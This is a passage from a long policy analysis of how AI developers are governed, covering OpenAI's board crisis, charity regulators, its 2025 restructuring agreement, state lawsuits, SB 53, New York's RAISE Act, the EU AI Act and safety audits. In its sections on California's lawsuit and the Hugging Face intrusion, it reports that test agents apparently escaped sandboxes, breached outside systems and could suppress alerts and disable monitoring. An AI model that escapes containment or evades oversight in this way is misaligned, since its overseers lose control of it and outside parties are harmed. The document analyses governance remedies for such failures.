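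One could object that managers' decisions contribute to engineering errors. Managers decide how much to spend on monitoring and whether to restart tests after an outage, and they will tend to decide badly when the company is in a hurry. California takes this view in its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, and the state's attorney general blamed an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

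The fault does not seem unique to OpenAI's board, though the attorney general may be right about the culture. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Anthropic's board is chosen differently and has no history of losing a public fight with its chief executive. If two companies governed so differently had similar accidents within months, the causes are more likely to be ones they share, such as the difficulty of containing these models or the speed at which both companies were building them. On the public evidence, the Hugging Face intrusion was an engineering failure and possibly a breach; it may also have been a board governance failure, but nobody has shown that.

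### Four questions for any remedy

The two failures are most likely to overlap when executives withhold information. The executives who decide whether to keep a safety promise also control most of what directors hear about it, so concealing one fact can result in both a broken promise and an uninformed board. In other respects, fixing one failure would not fix the other. More independent directors would not make a vague promise definite, and a fine for breaking a promise would not have kept OpenAI's employees from threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft.

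Rost, building on work by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, also argues that different kinds of secrecy need different remedies. A disclosure law works well if a company is hiding something that outsiders could understand. It does much less if the company also writes the standard, runs the tests and interprets the results, because outsiders would have no independent way to judge what it disclosed.

It makes sense to judge remedies for boards and promises in the same way. Remedy fit is the degree to which an outside remedy supplies the mechanism whose absence caused the failure. Four questions help to assess it:

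- Which missing mechanism does the remedy supply? A duty to tell directors about every model that skips a safety review would supply information. It might have helped with the release in India if executives knew about it, but not with an attack that no executive had noticed.
- Who can trigger it? If only the chief executive or a majority of the board can set a remedy in motion, it will probably fail when the chief executive is the problem or the board has just lost. An employee, a regulator or an injured outsider may be better placed, though each of them knows less than the executives do.
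- Which companies does it reach? A rule about nonprofit parents can affect OpenAI, but it has nothing to act on at Meta or xAI. A rule about published safety frameworks misses any developer that never published one, unless it also requires publication.
- Does it act before harm? A penalty can deter other companies, but it comes too late for the victim of the first breach. A power to halt a test or a release could prevent the harm, but only if whoever holds it learns of the danger in time, and OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done.

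## Charity regulators and the law of boards

The law ties a charity's money and property to its purpose. A charity has no shareholders to vote out directors who betray that purpose, and its beneficiaries are usually too many and too scattered to defend it themselves, so the law makes a public official responsible for defending it. In Delaware, where OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

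If directors abandon a nonprofit's purpose, the attorney general can investigate and sue, and a judge may block a transaction, order the return of assets or, in some states, remove directors. California's attorney general also supervises nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there, so OpenAI has two charity regulators. Directors still have a good deal of freedom, because judges will not usually second-guess how they pursue the purpose, and it is hard to prove that anyone has abandoned one as broad as making sure that AGI benefits humanity.

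A charity regulator can examine whether a nonprofit's directors are serving its purpose, and can press them to do so when executives, investors and employees are all pressing them to do otherwise. This power is much less useful for enforcing published promises, since a nonprofit might break a promise about testing while sincerely pursuing its mission.

Both attorneys general already had their powers in November 2023. But OpenAI's board gave in within four days, and a regulator who learns of a crisis from the news can do very little in that time. The regulators had much more influence a year later, when OpenAI wanted to restructure.

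### The bargain of October 2025

OpenAI initially proposed converting its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired an independent lawyer and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation lasted a year and a half, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025).

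In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Attorney General Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

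After the two attorneys general intervened, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October, both agreed not to object to the revised plan in exchange for concessions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

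The regulators got their concessions before OpenAI had done anything irreversible, which is rare for a legal remedy. They had leverage because OpenAI wanted something from them. They have less now that the restructuring is complete, so much depends on the wording of the clauses.

### Who chooses the directors

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with the state, gives the nonprofit's board the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. These powers come with a special class of shares, Class N, and last as long as the nonprofit holds those shares. The company also needs the nonprofit's approval for any change to its mission, any sale of the company, and almost any new shares that would carry a vote on directors.

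These clauses support the nonprofit board's authority to dismiss the chief executive, because the board could replace any company directors who refused to act. The agreement does not describe the power to remove directors as "sole", so investors could also have a similar power. If they did, they could remove a director they disliked, but the nonprofit would still choose the replacement.

None of this would have changed November 2023. OpenAI's board had clear authority to dismiss Altman and used it.

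The independence clauses might have made more difference. They require most of the company's directors to be independent, which excludes employees and managers. Not For Private Gain (2026) later reviewed OpenAI's compliance and found that Altman was the only manager on either board. With an independent majority in 2023, the outside directors could have acted without Sutskever's vote, and probably earlier.

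However, a director who is not an employee can still be friendly to the chief executive. Not For Private Gain found that six of the foundation's ten directors, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and David Vélez and Robin Vince lead banks that are OpenAI customers. The company's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's judgement.

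The nonprofit also had to have a second director, besides the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, who did not sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, that left nine of the foundation's eleven directors on both boards. Replacing the company's directors would take a majority of six votes, so Christiano and the committee's chair would need support from four of the nine people they might be replacing. The nonprofit's right to overrule the company's board is therefore a very weak check while the two boards have nearly the same members.

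Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties. The company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

### Safety decisions and the power to halt a release

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This rule supports the directors' independence by forbidding them to put investors first when investors are most likely to object. Not For Private Gain regarded it as the most important concession.

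It is also narrower than the protection it replaced. The directors who dismissed Altman had no duty to investors on any subject. Their successors on the company's board may weigh investors' interests on every subject except safety and security, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets those terms. They surely cover a decision to release a dangerous model, but it is less clear whether they cover a monitoring budget or a deadline for the next model.

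A director who follows the rule can still reach the answer that investors want. If OpenAI were about to lose its lead to a careless rival, a director could sincerely argue that releasing a risky model serves humanity because the rival would do worse. Anthropic's reasoning was similar when it rewrote its policy. Sutskever and Toner both appealed to the mission in November 2023 but drew opposite conclusions about whether OpenAI should survive. Removing profit from the discussion would not have settled their disagreement.

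The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, has more concrete powers. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and it can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general but hasn't made it public.

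Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested two delays, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. But unopposed delays are a weak test of the committee's power, and it has not yet publicly stopped a release that the chief executive was determined to make.

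A committee like this could have given OpenAI's directors a milder option in 2023. They distrusted what Altman told them, and the only strong step they took was to dismiss him. If they had instead halted one release until they received the safety records, the staff would have had less reason to revolt, because few people resign over a delay. A halt might not have been enough, since the directors said their problem was a pattern of behaviour rather than a particular model.

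Tests of unreleased models, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, are a harder case. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, so it can presumably demand safeguards during a test, but the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

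### What directors and regulators learn

The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, which gives him some independence, but he may attend all meetings of the board and its committees. He also receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and any additional safety information they are given.

This clause is weak because it gives the chair a right only to what the company's directors have already received. If an executive keeps a document from them, the chair has no right to it either. Toner complained that Altman withheld information from the board in this way. If she was right, a chair with full observation rights would have been misinformed along with the directors.

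A less prominent but potentially more useful clause requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what that includes, the nonprofit's board decides. The directors could use this clause to create a small oversight office whose staff read test results themselves and speak to the engineers. With such an office in 2023, the board might have found out about a skipped safety review without relying on Altman's account.

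The nonprofit seems not to have done this. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Taylor told the court in *Musk v. Altman* that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Lack of money can't be the reason, because the nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, CalMatters reported, and has since risen in value.

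The attorneys general secured information for themselves too. The California Department of Justice can expect:

- meetings every three months with senior people from the company, and twice a year with members of a committee of the nonprofit's board;
- 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California;
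- experts of its choice to review those transactions, at the nonprofit's expense;
- notice of any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority.

The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

In 2023 the meetings might have mattered more than the paperwork, because they would have given a director who doubted the chief executive a regular chance to tell someone with the power to demand records. But the regulators would have depended mainly on the same executives for other information. OpenAI has a strong reason to be accurate with them, because Bonta's promise not to object relies on the information it gave him.

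### Why the dismissal would still have failed

Neither agreement would have made Altman's dismissal last. The employees could still have threatened to leave for Microsoft, because charity regulators cannot forbid people to change jobs.

The regulators might have slowed the reversal. OpenAI agreed within four days to replace most of its board. California requires 21 days' notice of some changes, but replacing directors is not one of them. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover the departure of most of a board. If such a rule had existed in 2023, a regulator could have asked, before the directors left, why they were leaving. But three weeks of uncertainty could easily have driven away more of OpenAI's staff.

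An attorney general could also have helped the directors persuade the staff, who had no examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty. A public official who had seen the evidence beforehand might have convinced some of them that the board had a case.

### Who may sue

Few people can sue to enforce a charity's purpose. The attorney general can, and a director usually can on the nonprofit's behalf. Some states let the attorney general authorise an outsider to bring the case, and donors can sometimes sue if they gave money on specific terms. Members of the public can't sue merely because the charity exists to benefit them, so the people OpenAI's mission is meant to serve have to rely on two elected officials, the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

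Those officials also have other interests. California's first numbered condition concerns the location of OpenAI's headquarters, and the agreement's preamble refers to thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars of economic impact in the state each year. An official who has just secured a large employer's promise to stay may hesitate to sue it. Bonta did secure real concessions, and this doesn't mean that he traded safety for jobs, but the Californians who elect him are only some of the people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit.

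In a clause-by-clause review in September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with three provisions, which cover mission-only decisions, independent directors and resources for the nonprofit. It did not find a definite violation of any clause, partly because many of the relevant documents are private. Outsiders who do find a violation can only complain to the attorneys general.

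In May 2026 a coalition asked California to reopen its agreement with OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta has some room to do so. His non-objection depended on OpenAI having given him all the material facts, and he reserved all his rights. If he learned that OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that this condition had failed. If OpenAI was honest but has since broken a clause, he can take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. An argument that he merely struck a bad bargain is weaker, because neither side can terminate the agreement without the other's written consent.

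Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 under laws other than charity law. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, but the statutes in its caption concern unfair competition and public nuisance.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose as a private citizen. He had given it $38 million in its early years and claimed that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's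 lawyers replied that Musk had donated without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

The court never decided who was right, because nine jurors found on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates for his three claims, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021.

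According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. Molo correctly told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". OpenAI's lead lawyer took the quick verdict as a sign that the whole case was contrived, but the verdict does not show whether OpenAI kept to its charitable purpose.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, International Business Times reported on a separate appeal there, in a case in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

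The case also shows why charity law depends on public officials. A donor has only a few years to sue, and may not realise for some time that a gradual change amounts to a betrayal. California gives its attorney general ten years for most claims of this kind, so the deadlines that barred Musk's claims would not necessarily stop the state from suing.

### Developers with no nonprofit parent

OpenAI is the only frontier developer subject to charity law. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic have no nonprofit parent, so no charity regulator can ask whether their directors are serving a charitable purpose. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Trust is not a charity that owns the company. Corporate law is the main law governing these four developers' boards.

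Directors of an ordinary company owe it the basic duties of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests above their own, and care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, loyalty includes a duty of oversight. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it produces.

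Delaware's Supreme Court applied directors' duty of oversight to physical safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A listeria outbreak linked to the ice-cream maker Blue Bell had killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the directors had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety, although warnings had reached the managers. The court let the case proceed because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream.

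An AI developer's board that never set up a way to hear about dangerous test results would be exposed to the same claim, whether or not the company had a public mission. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers also have oversight duties, including a duty to report serious warnings upwards. These rules address the information that a board needs, and they apply at companies that charity law doesn't cover.

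They are still difficult to enforce. A shareholder normally has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, and a board that receives regular reports but responds badly to them will usually win. The shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people it harmed.

Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit, the company's stated purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Directors can therefore delay a dangerous model without claiming that the delay will raise profits. But they can usually defend releasing it too, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have made.

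Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need a substantial stake. Together, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, when it was still private. The threshold was then:

2% × $852 billion ≈ $17 billion

Very few investors hold that much, and those who do have little reason to complain that the company puts too much weight on profit. The OpenAI Foundation, which held 26% at the restructuring, easily qualifies, but the directors bringing the suit would mostly also be defendants.

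A stock-market listing makes such a suit much more realistic. After Anthropic's listing in November 2026, a campaign group could in principle buy $2 million of its shares and challenge how the directors balance safety against profit. The group would still have to meet the usual rules for shareholder suits, including having owned the shares at the time of the disputed conduct. The statute also protects directors unless their decision was uninformed, self-interested or plainly unreasonable.

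## Deception law and laws that make safety policies binding

Consumer-protection law applies to every frontier developer, whoever chooses its directors. It gives voluntary safety promises some legal force, because a company can break the law by making a false statement about its safety practices, even if nobody required the statement. In January 2026 California added a transparency statute that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

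Deception law works best against statements about the present. If a company tells the public that it monitors all its tests and it doesn't, the statement is false when it is made. A promise is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it and then changed its mind. Courts generally treat a broken promise as fraud only if the company never intended to keep it.

By that standard, OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power was not deceptive if the company meant to provide it. A deception claim over Anthropic's duty to pause would be even weaker, since the company withdrew that duty openly. Google's statement that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release is much easier to check because it concerns a past event, and a regulator could demand the test results.

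The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It has long brought deception cases against companies that ignored their own privacy policies, so enforcing a policy that a company wrote for itself is not new. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the order.

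In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. An inquiry is not an accusation, and the agency does not appear to have made any findings.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in state court in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Reuters describes the case as the first that a state has brought over cyberattacks by OpenAI's models. Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. No court has tested the state's allegations about OpenAI's conduct.

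The state's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice was fraudulent, the state has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive or that any particular customer relied on the statements. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, which is more than it needs to prove to show a fraudulent practice.

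The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with several assurances:

- that it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- that it monitored its models robustly;
- that its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it tests models, were strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage;
- that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

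The state alleges that, despite these assurances, OpenAI deliberately left protections out of experimental models, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this is the company's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had publicly disclosed.

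The allegation about monitoring looks easiest to support. NPR reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

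But to prove deception, the state has to show bad monitoring and also connect each failure to something OpenAI told the public. The exact words and dates matter. If OpenAI said only that it tests models in sandboxes, that could be true even though a sandbox failed. The state would have a stronger case if OpenAI said its sandboxes would contain the models, especially if it repeated this after late May 2026, when some of its staff had seen an agent reach the internet. Breaking an internal policy is not deceptive unless OpenAI had told the public that it followed the policy.

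OpenAI could also argue that the statements didn't matter to customers. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday probably never asked how the company isolates unreleased models, but a hospital or bank deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its systems might well have.

The other claim, public nuisance, doesn't depend on what OpenAI said. According to IBTimes UK, a public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people, and California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If the state won on this claim alone, it would have shown that OpenAI endangered people, but not that it broke a promise. The lawsuit is therefore evidence of broken safety commitments only to the extent that the allegations about misleading statements succeed.

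The complaint's introduction mentions neither SB 53, the state's new frontier AI statute, nor the 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring. This doesn't completely rule out a role for SB 53, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state base an unfair competition claim on violations of other laws. But Reuters and the Associated Press describe only consumer-protection and nuisance claims.

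Bonta may have preferred the older Unfair Competition Law because it is broader. SB 53 forbids false statements about "catastrophic" risk, which it defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The older law has no such threshold.

### What California could win

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained through unfair competition, and give up the resulting profits. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both the company and the foundation, the penalties would be trivial:

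80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations very differently. In a California case over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted individual communications with doctors and patients, and Johnson & Johnson ended up owing about $302 million. If a court found that OpenAI had made a million misleading communications, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. In a separate deception case over ChatGPT's effects on its users, Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

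An injunction would probably matter more than the money, because it would legally require OpenAI to do something it had previously only claimed to do. A judge could order the company to monitor its tests in specified ways and hold it in contempt of court if it didn't.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical reports and stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general. This is a poor answer to the deception claim, because a problem at Anthropic or Meta doesn't make OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards true. It works better against the nuisance claim, since OpenAI can argue that if nobody yet knows how to contain these models reliably, it was about as careful as anyone could be. The state can reply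 that OpenAI could have waited. OpenAI may not be the only target for long, as TheWrap reports that Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. California alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If the case survives OpenAI's attempts to have it dismissed, a judge can supervise the exchange of documents and settle disputes about what OpenAI must produce. The state could then compare the company's public assurances with its private records, which outsiders could not do for most of the alleged breaches described earlier.

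Private groups can also sue under this law, but with less power. On 12 November several nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The nonprofits want a court order to stop the companies from developing advanced AI further, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which may be difficult for campaign groups, and they can't collect civil penalties. But their case covers companies that charity regulators can't act against.

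### Three laws on safety frameworks

A deception case depends on a company's voluntary statements, so a developer can protect itself by saying less. Transparency statutes address this by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all apply to developers of the most capable models, but they differ in how they treat a company's own safety policy.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
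|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| **Who has the main safety duties** | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Essentially the same group | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| **What the developer must disclose** | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and model reports, on California's pattern | Mostly documents for regulators; the public gets a summary of the training data |
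| **Is departing from its own framework a violation?** | Yes | Yes | Not in itself, but failing to assess and reduce systemic risk is |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models as well as from its released products. If the law had been in force in 2024, a company that missed a publication deadline, as xAI did after Seoul, would have risked a fine.

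Under the statute's own deception rule, a large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This exception does not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

SB 53 restricts revisions much less. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It can therefore weaken a rule, release a model the old rule would have prohibited, and tell the public afterwards. Nobody independent of the executives has to approve the change. Anthropic gave the public more notice of its February 2026 rewrite than SB 53 requires.

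The EU's approach depends less on companies' promises. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter write a framework and send it to the European Commission's AI Office, but they publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risk. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance by other means. The EU's rules may therefore give regulators more information than California's do, but give journalists and researchers less.

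### Enforcement so far

Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under any of the three laws. New York's law had not yet taken effect in November 2026, and the Commission had gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only three months earlier.

California has had the longest time to enforce such a law. In February 2026 the Midas Project made a legal complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, alleging that OpenAI had violated the state's law, SB 53, by releasing the model without safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI disputes that reading of the framework, and no public enforcement action has followed.

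The law improves on the voluntary system in this case, because a court could now decide what the framework meant. If the court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would have broken the law by departing from its policy, even if it sincerely believed its own interpretation. But only the attorney general can bring the case, and we can't tell from his silence whether he found the complaint weak, is still investigating, or had more urgent work for his lawyers.

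The maximum penalty gives him little reason to hurry. Press reports in August 2026 put OpenAI's revenue run rate, its current revenue projected over a year, at more than $40 billion. At that rate OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes:

$1 million ÷ $40 billion × 525,600 minutes ≈ 13 minutes

The EU's maximum of 3% would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. The real ceiling would be lower for now, because the EU uses turnover from the previous financial year and OpenAI has grown quickly. On these figures, the EU's maximum is 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation.

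California's penalty can be smaller than the cost of keeping an inconvenient promise. At this rate, OpenAI's revenue is about $770 million a week. If delaying a model for a week cost the company just 1% of that, the delay would cost $7.7 million, several times the maximum fine for releasing the model on schedule. A company that cared only about money would therefore release the model and pay the fine.

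Few companies consider only the size of the fine. A finding that a developer broke its safety policy could also frighten customers, help injured people who sue, and annoy legislators. A prosecutor may also find several violations in one episode. Even so, SB 53 relies heavily on embarrassment, which critics of voluntary commitments already thought was too weak. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it, which is a stronger tool than any fine.

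### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

Lawyers advise clients not to promise more than they have to. If a state fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, a developer can reduce its risk by writing a framework that is almost impossible to break. The public might then get weaker promises than it had when they were voluntary.

SB 53 can expose a developer to more liability for a precise safety promise than for a vague one. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that scores above 20% on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures" if a model seems dangerous. If each releases a model that scores 22%, the first has violated SB 53, while the second can probably show that it considered some measures.

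There is some evidence that developers would take advantage of this. Many frameworks already used phrases like "may consider" before any law could penalise a departure from them, and OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex rested on ambiguous wording. Developers can also keep legal and voluntary promises in separate documents, and might put their most ambitious promises in the one that is harder to enforce. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It is too early to tell whether SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer overall. Anthropic weakened its duty to pause eight weeks after the law took effect, but it gave other reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law contributed.

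Supporters of these laws can reply that a legislature is able to set minimum content rather than accept whatever a company writes. SB 53 does this in part by listing subjects that every framework must address, including how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model crosses one, how it secures unreleased models and how it responds to incidents.

But California's list mostly specifies which subjects a framework must cover, and developers can decide how strict to be. In the example, the second developer would have to describe some threshold, but could set it at 90%. The EU's law handles the problem better because developers have a duty to reduce systemic risk regardless of what they promise in their frameworks. Both developers would have to persuade the AI Office that a model scoring 22% was safe enough to release, and vague wording would make that harder.

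The objection is a good one against laws that only hold companies to their own words, but much weaker against laws that also set a standard. California could strengthen its law without choosing safety thresholds itself, by requiring each framework to state a measurable limit and name the person who decides whether a model has crossed it, and by letting courts resolve unclear wording against the developer. A legislature may still choose bad minimum requirements while the science of testing is young, and companies may then treat the minimum as all they need to do.

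### Why these laws don't restore a board's power

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had trouble getting reliable information from Altman and then couldn't make his dismissal last. Consumer-protection law deals with what a company tells the public, and no consumer hears a chief executive mislead the directors in a private meeting. SB 53's rule against false statements doesn't obviously help either, because it applies to statements by the developer, and the directors are part of the developer.

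The new laws may help directors indirectly. Directors can question executives about a published report on a model. Once a framework has legal force, ignoring it breaks the law, and directors of a Delaware company who knowingly allow that violate their duty of loyalty. A director who wants to delay a release can now cite legal risk as well as the company's mission, which may persuade colleagues who care mainly about money. But the laws don't give directors more votes or stop employees from leaving.

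Some states are putting pressure on executives directly rather than through the board. The Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold Altman personally liable in its June 2026 lawsuit. Four of the ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. If Florida won, a chief executive would have a reason to be careful even with a powerless board. California has instead named the OpenAI Foundation, so the nonprofit that is supposed to restrain the company could have to use charitable funds to pay penalties for the company's conduct.

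Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC is the best example of a deception case changing a company's board. The company had to pay $5 billion and create a privacy committee of independent directors whom Mark Zuckerberg could not easily remove, and he had to certify regularly that the company was complying. A court or regulator could impose similar terms on an AI developer, including a committee responsible for safety. But Facebook's committee dealt only with privacy, and Zuckerberg kept his voting control, so the directors still could not dismiss him.

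## Audits of conduct and audits of governance

Facebook's 2019 settlement also required an outside assessor to examine the company's privacy programme every two years, gather evidence instead of relying mainly on managers' word, and report each quarter to the new committee of directors. An AI developer could have a similar assessor for safety, but assessing safety could mean at least two quite different jobs.

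An outside auditor can check whether a company did what its safety framework says (a conformity audit) or whether its board and internal controls have the information, independence and power they are supposed to have (a governance audit). A company can pass either one and fail the other.

### Did the company run the test it promised?

Suppose a developer promises that before any release it will put 200 questions about biological weapons to the final version of the model. To check this, a conformity auditor needs:

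- the text of the framework on the day of the release, since companies sometimes replace one version with another at the same address;
- a record that identifies exactly which version of the model the company released;
- the logs of the test, with dates, settings and the version tested;
- the name of whoever approved the release, and the time of the approval.

If staff put all 200 questions to a version three weeks older than the released one and repeated only 40 on the final version, the auditor would find that the company ran 20% of the promised test on the model it released. The company's executives should then run the other 160 questions, and restrict the model if the answers are dangerous. If the framework has legal force, a regulator should also decide whether to seek a penalty.

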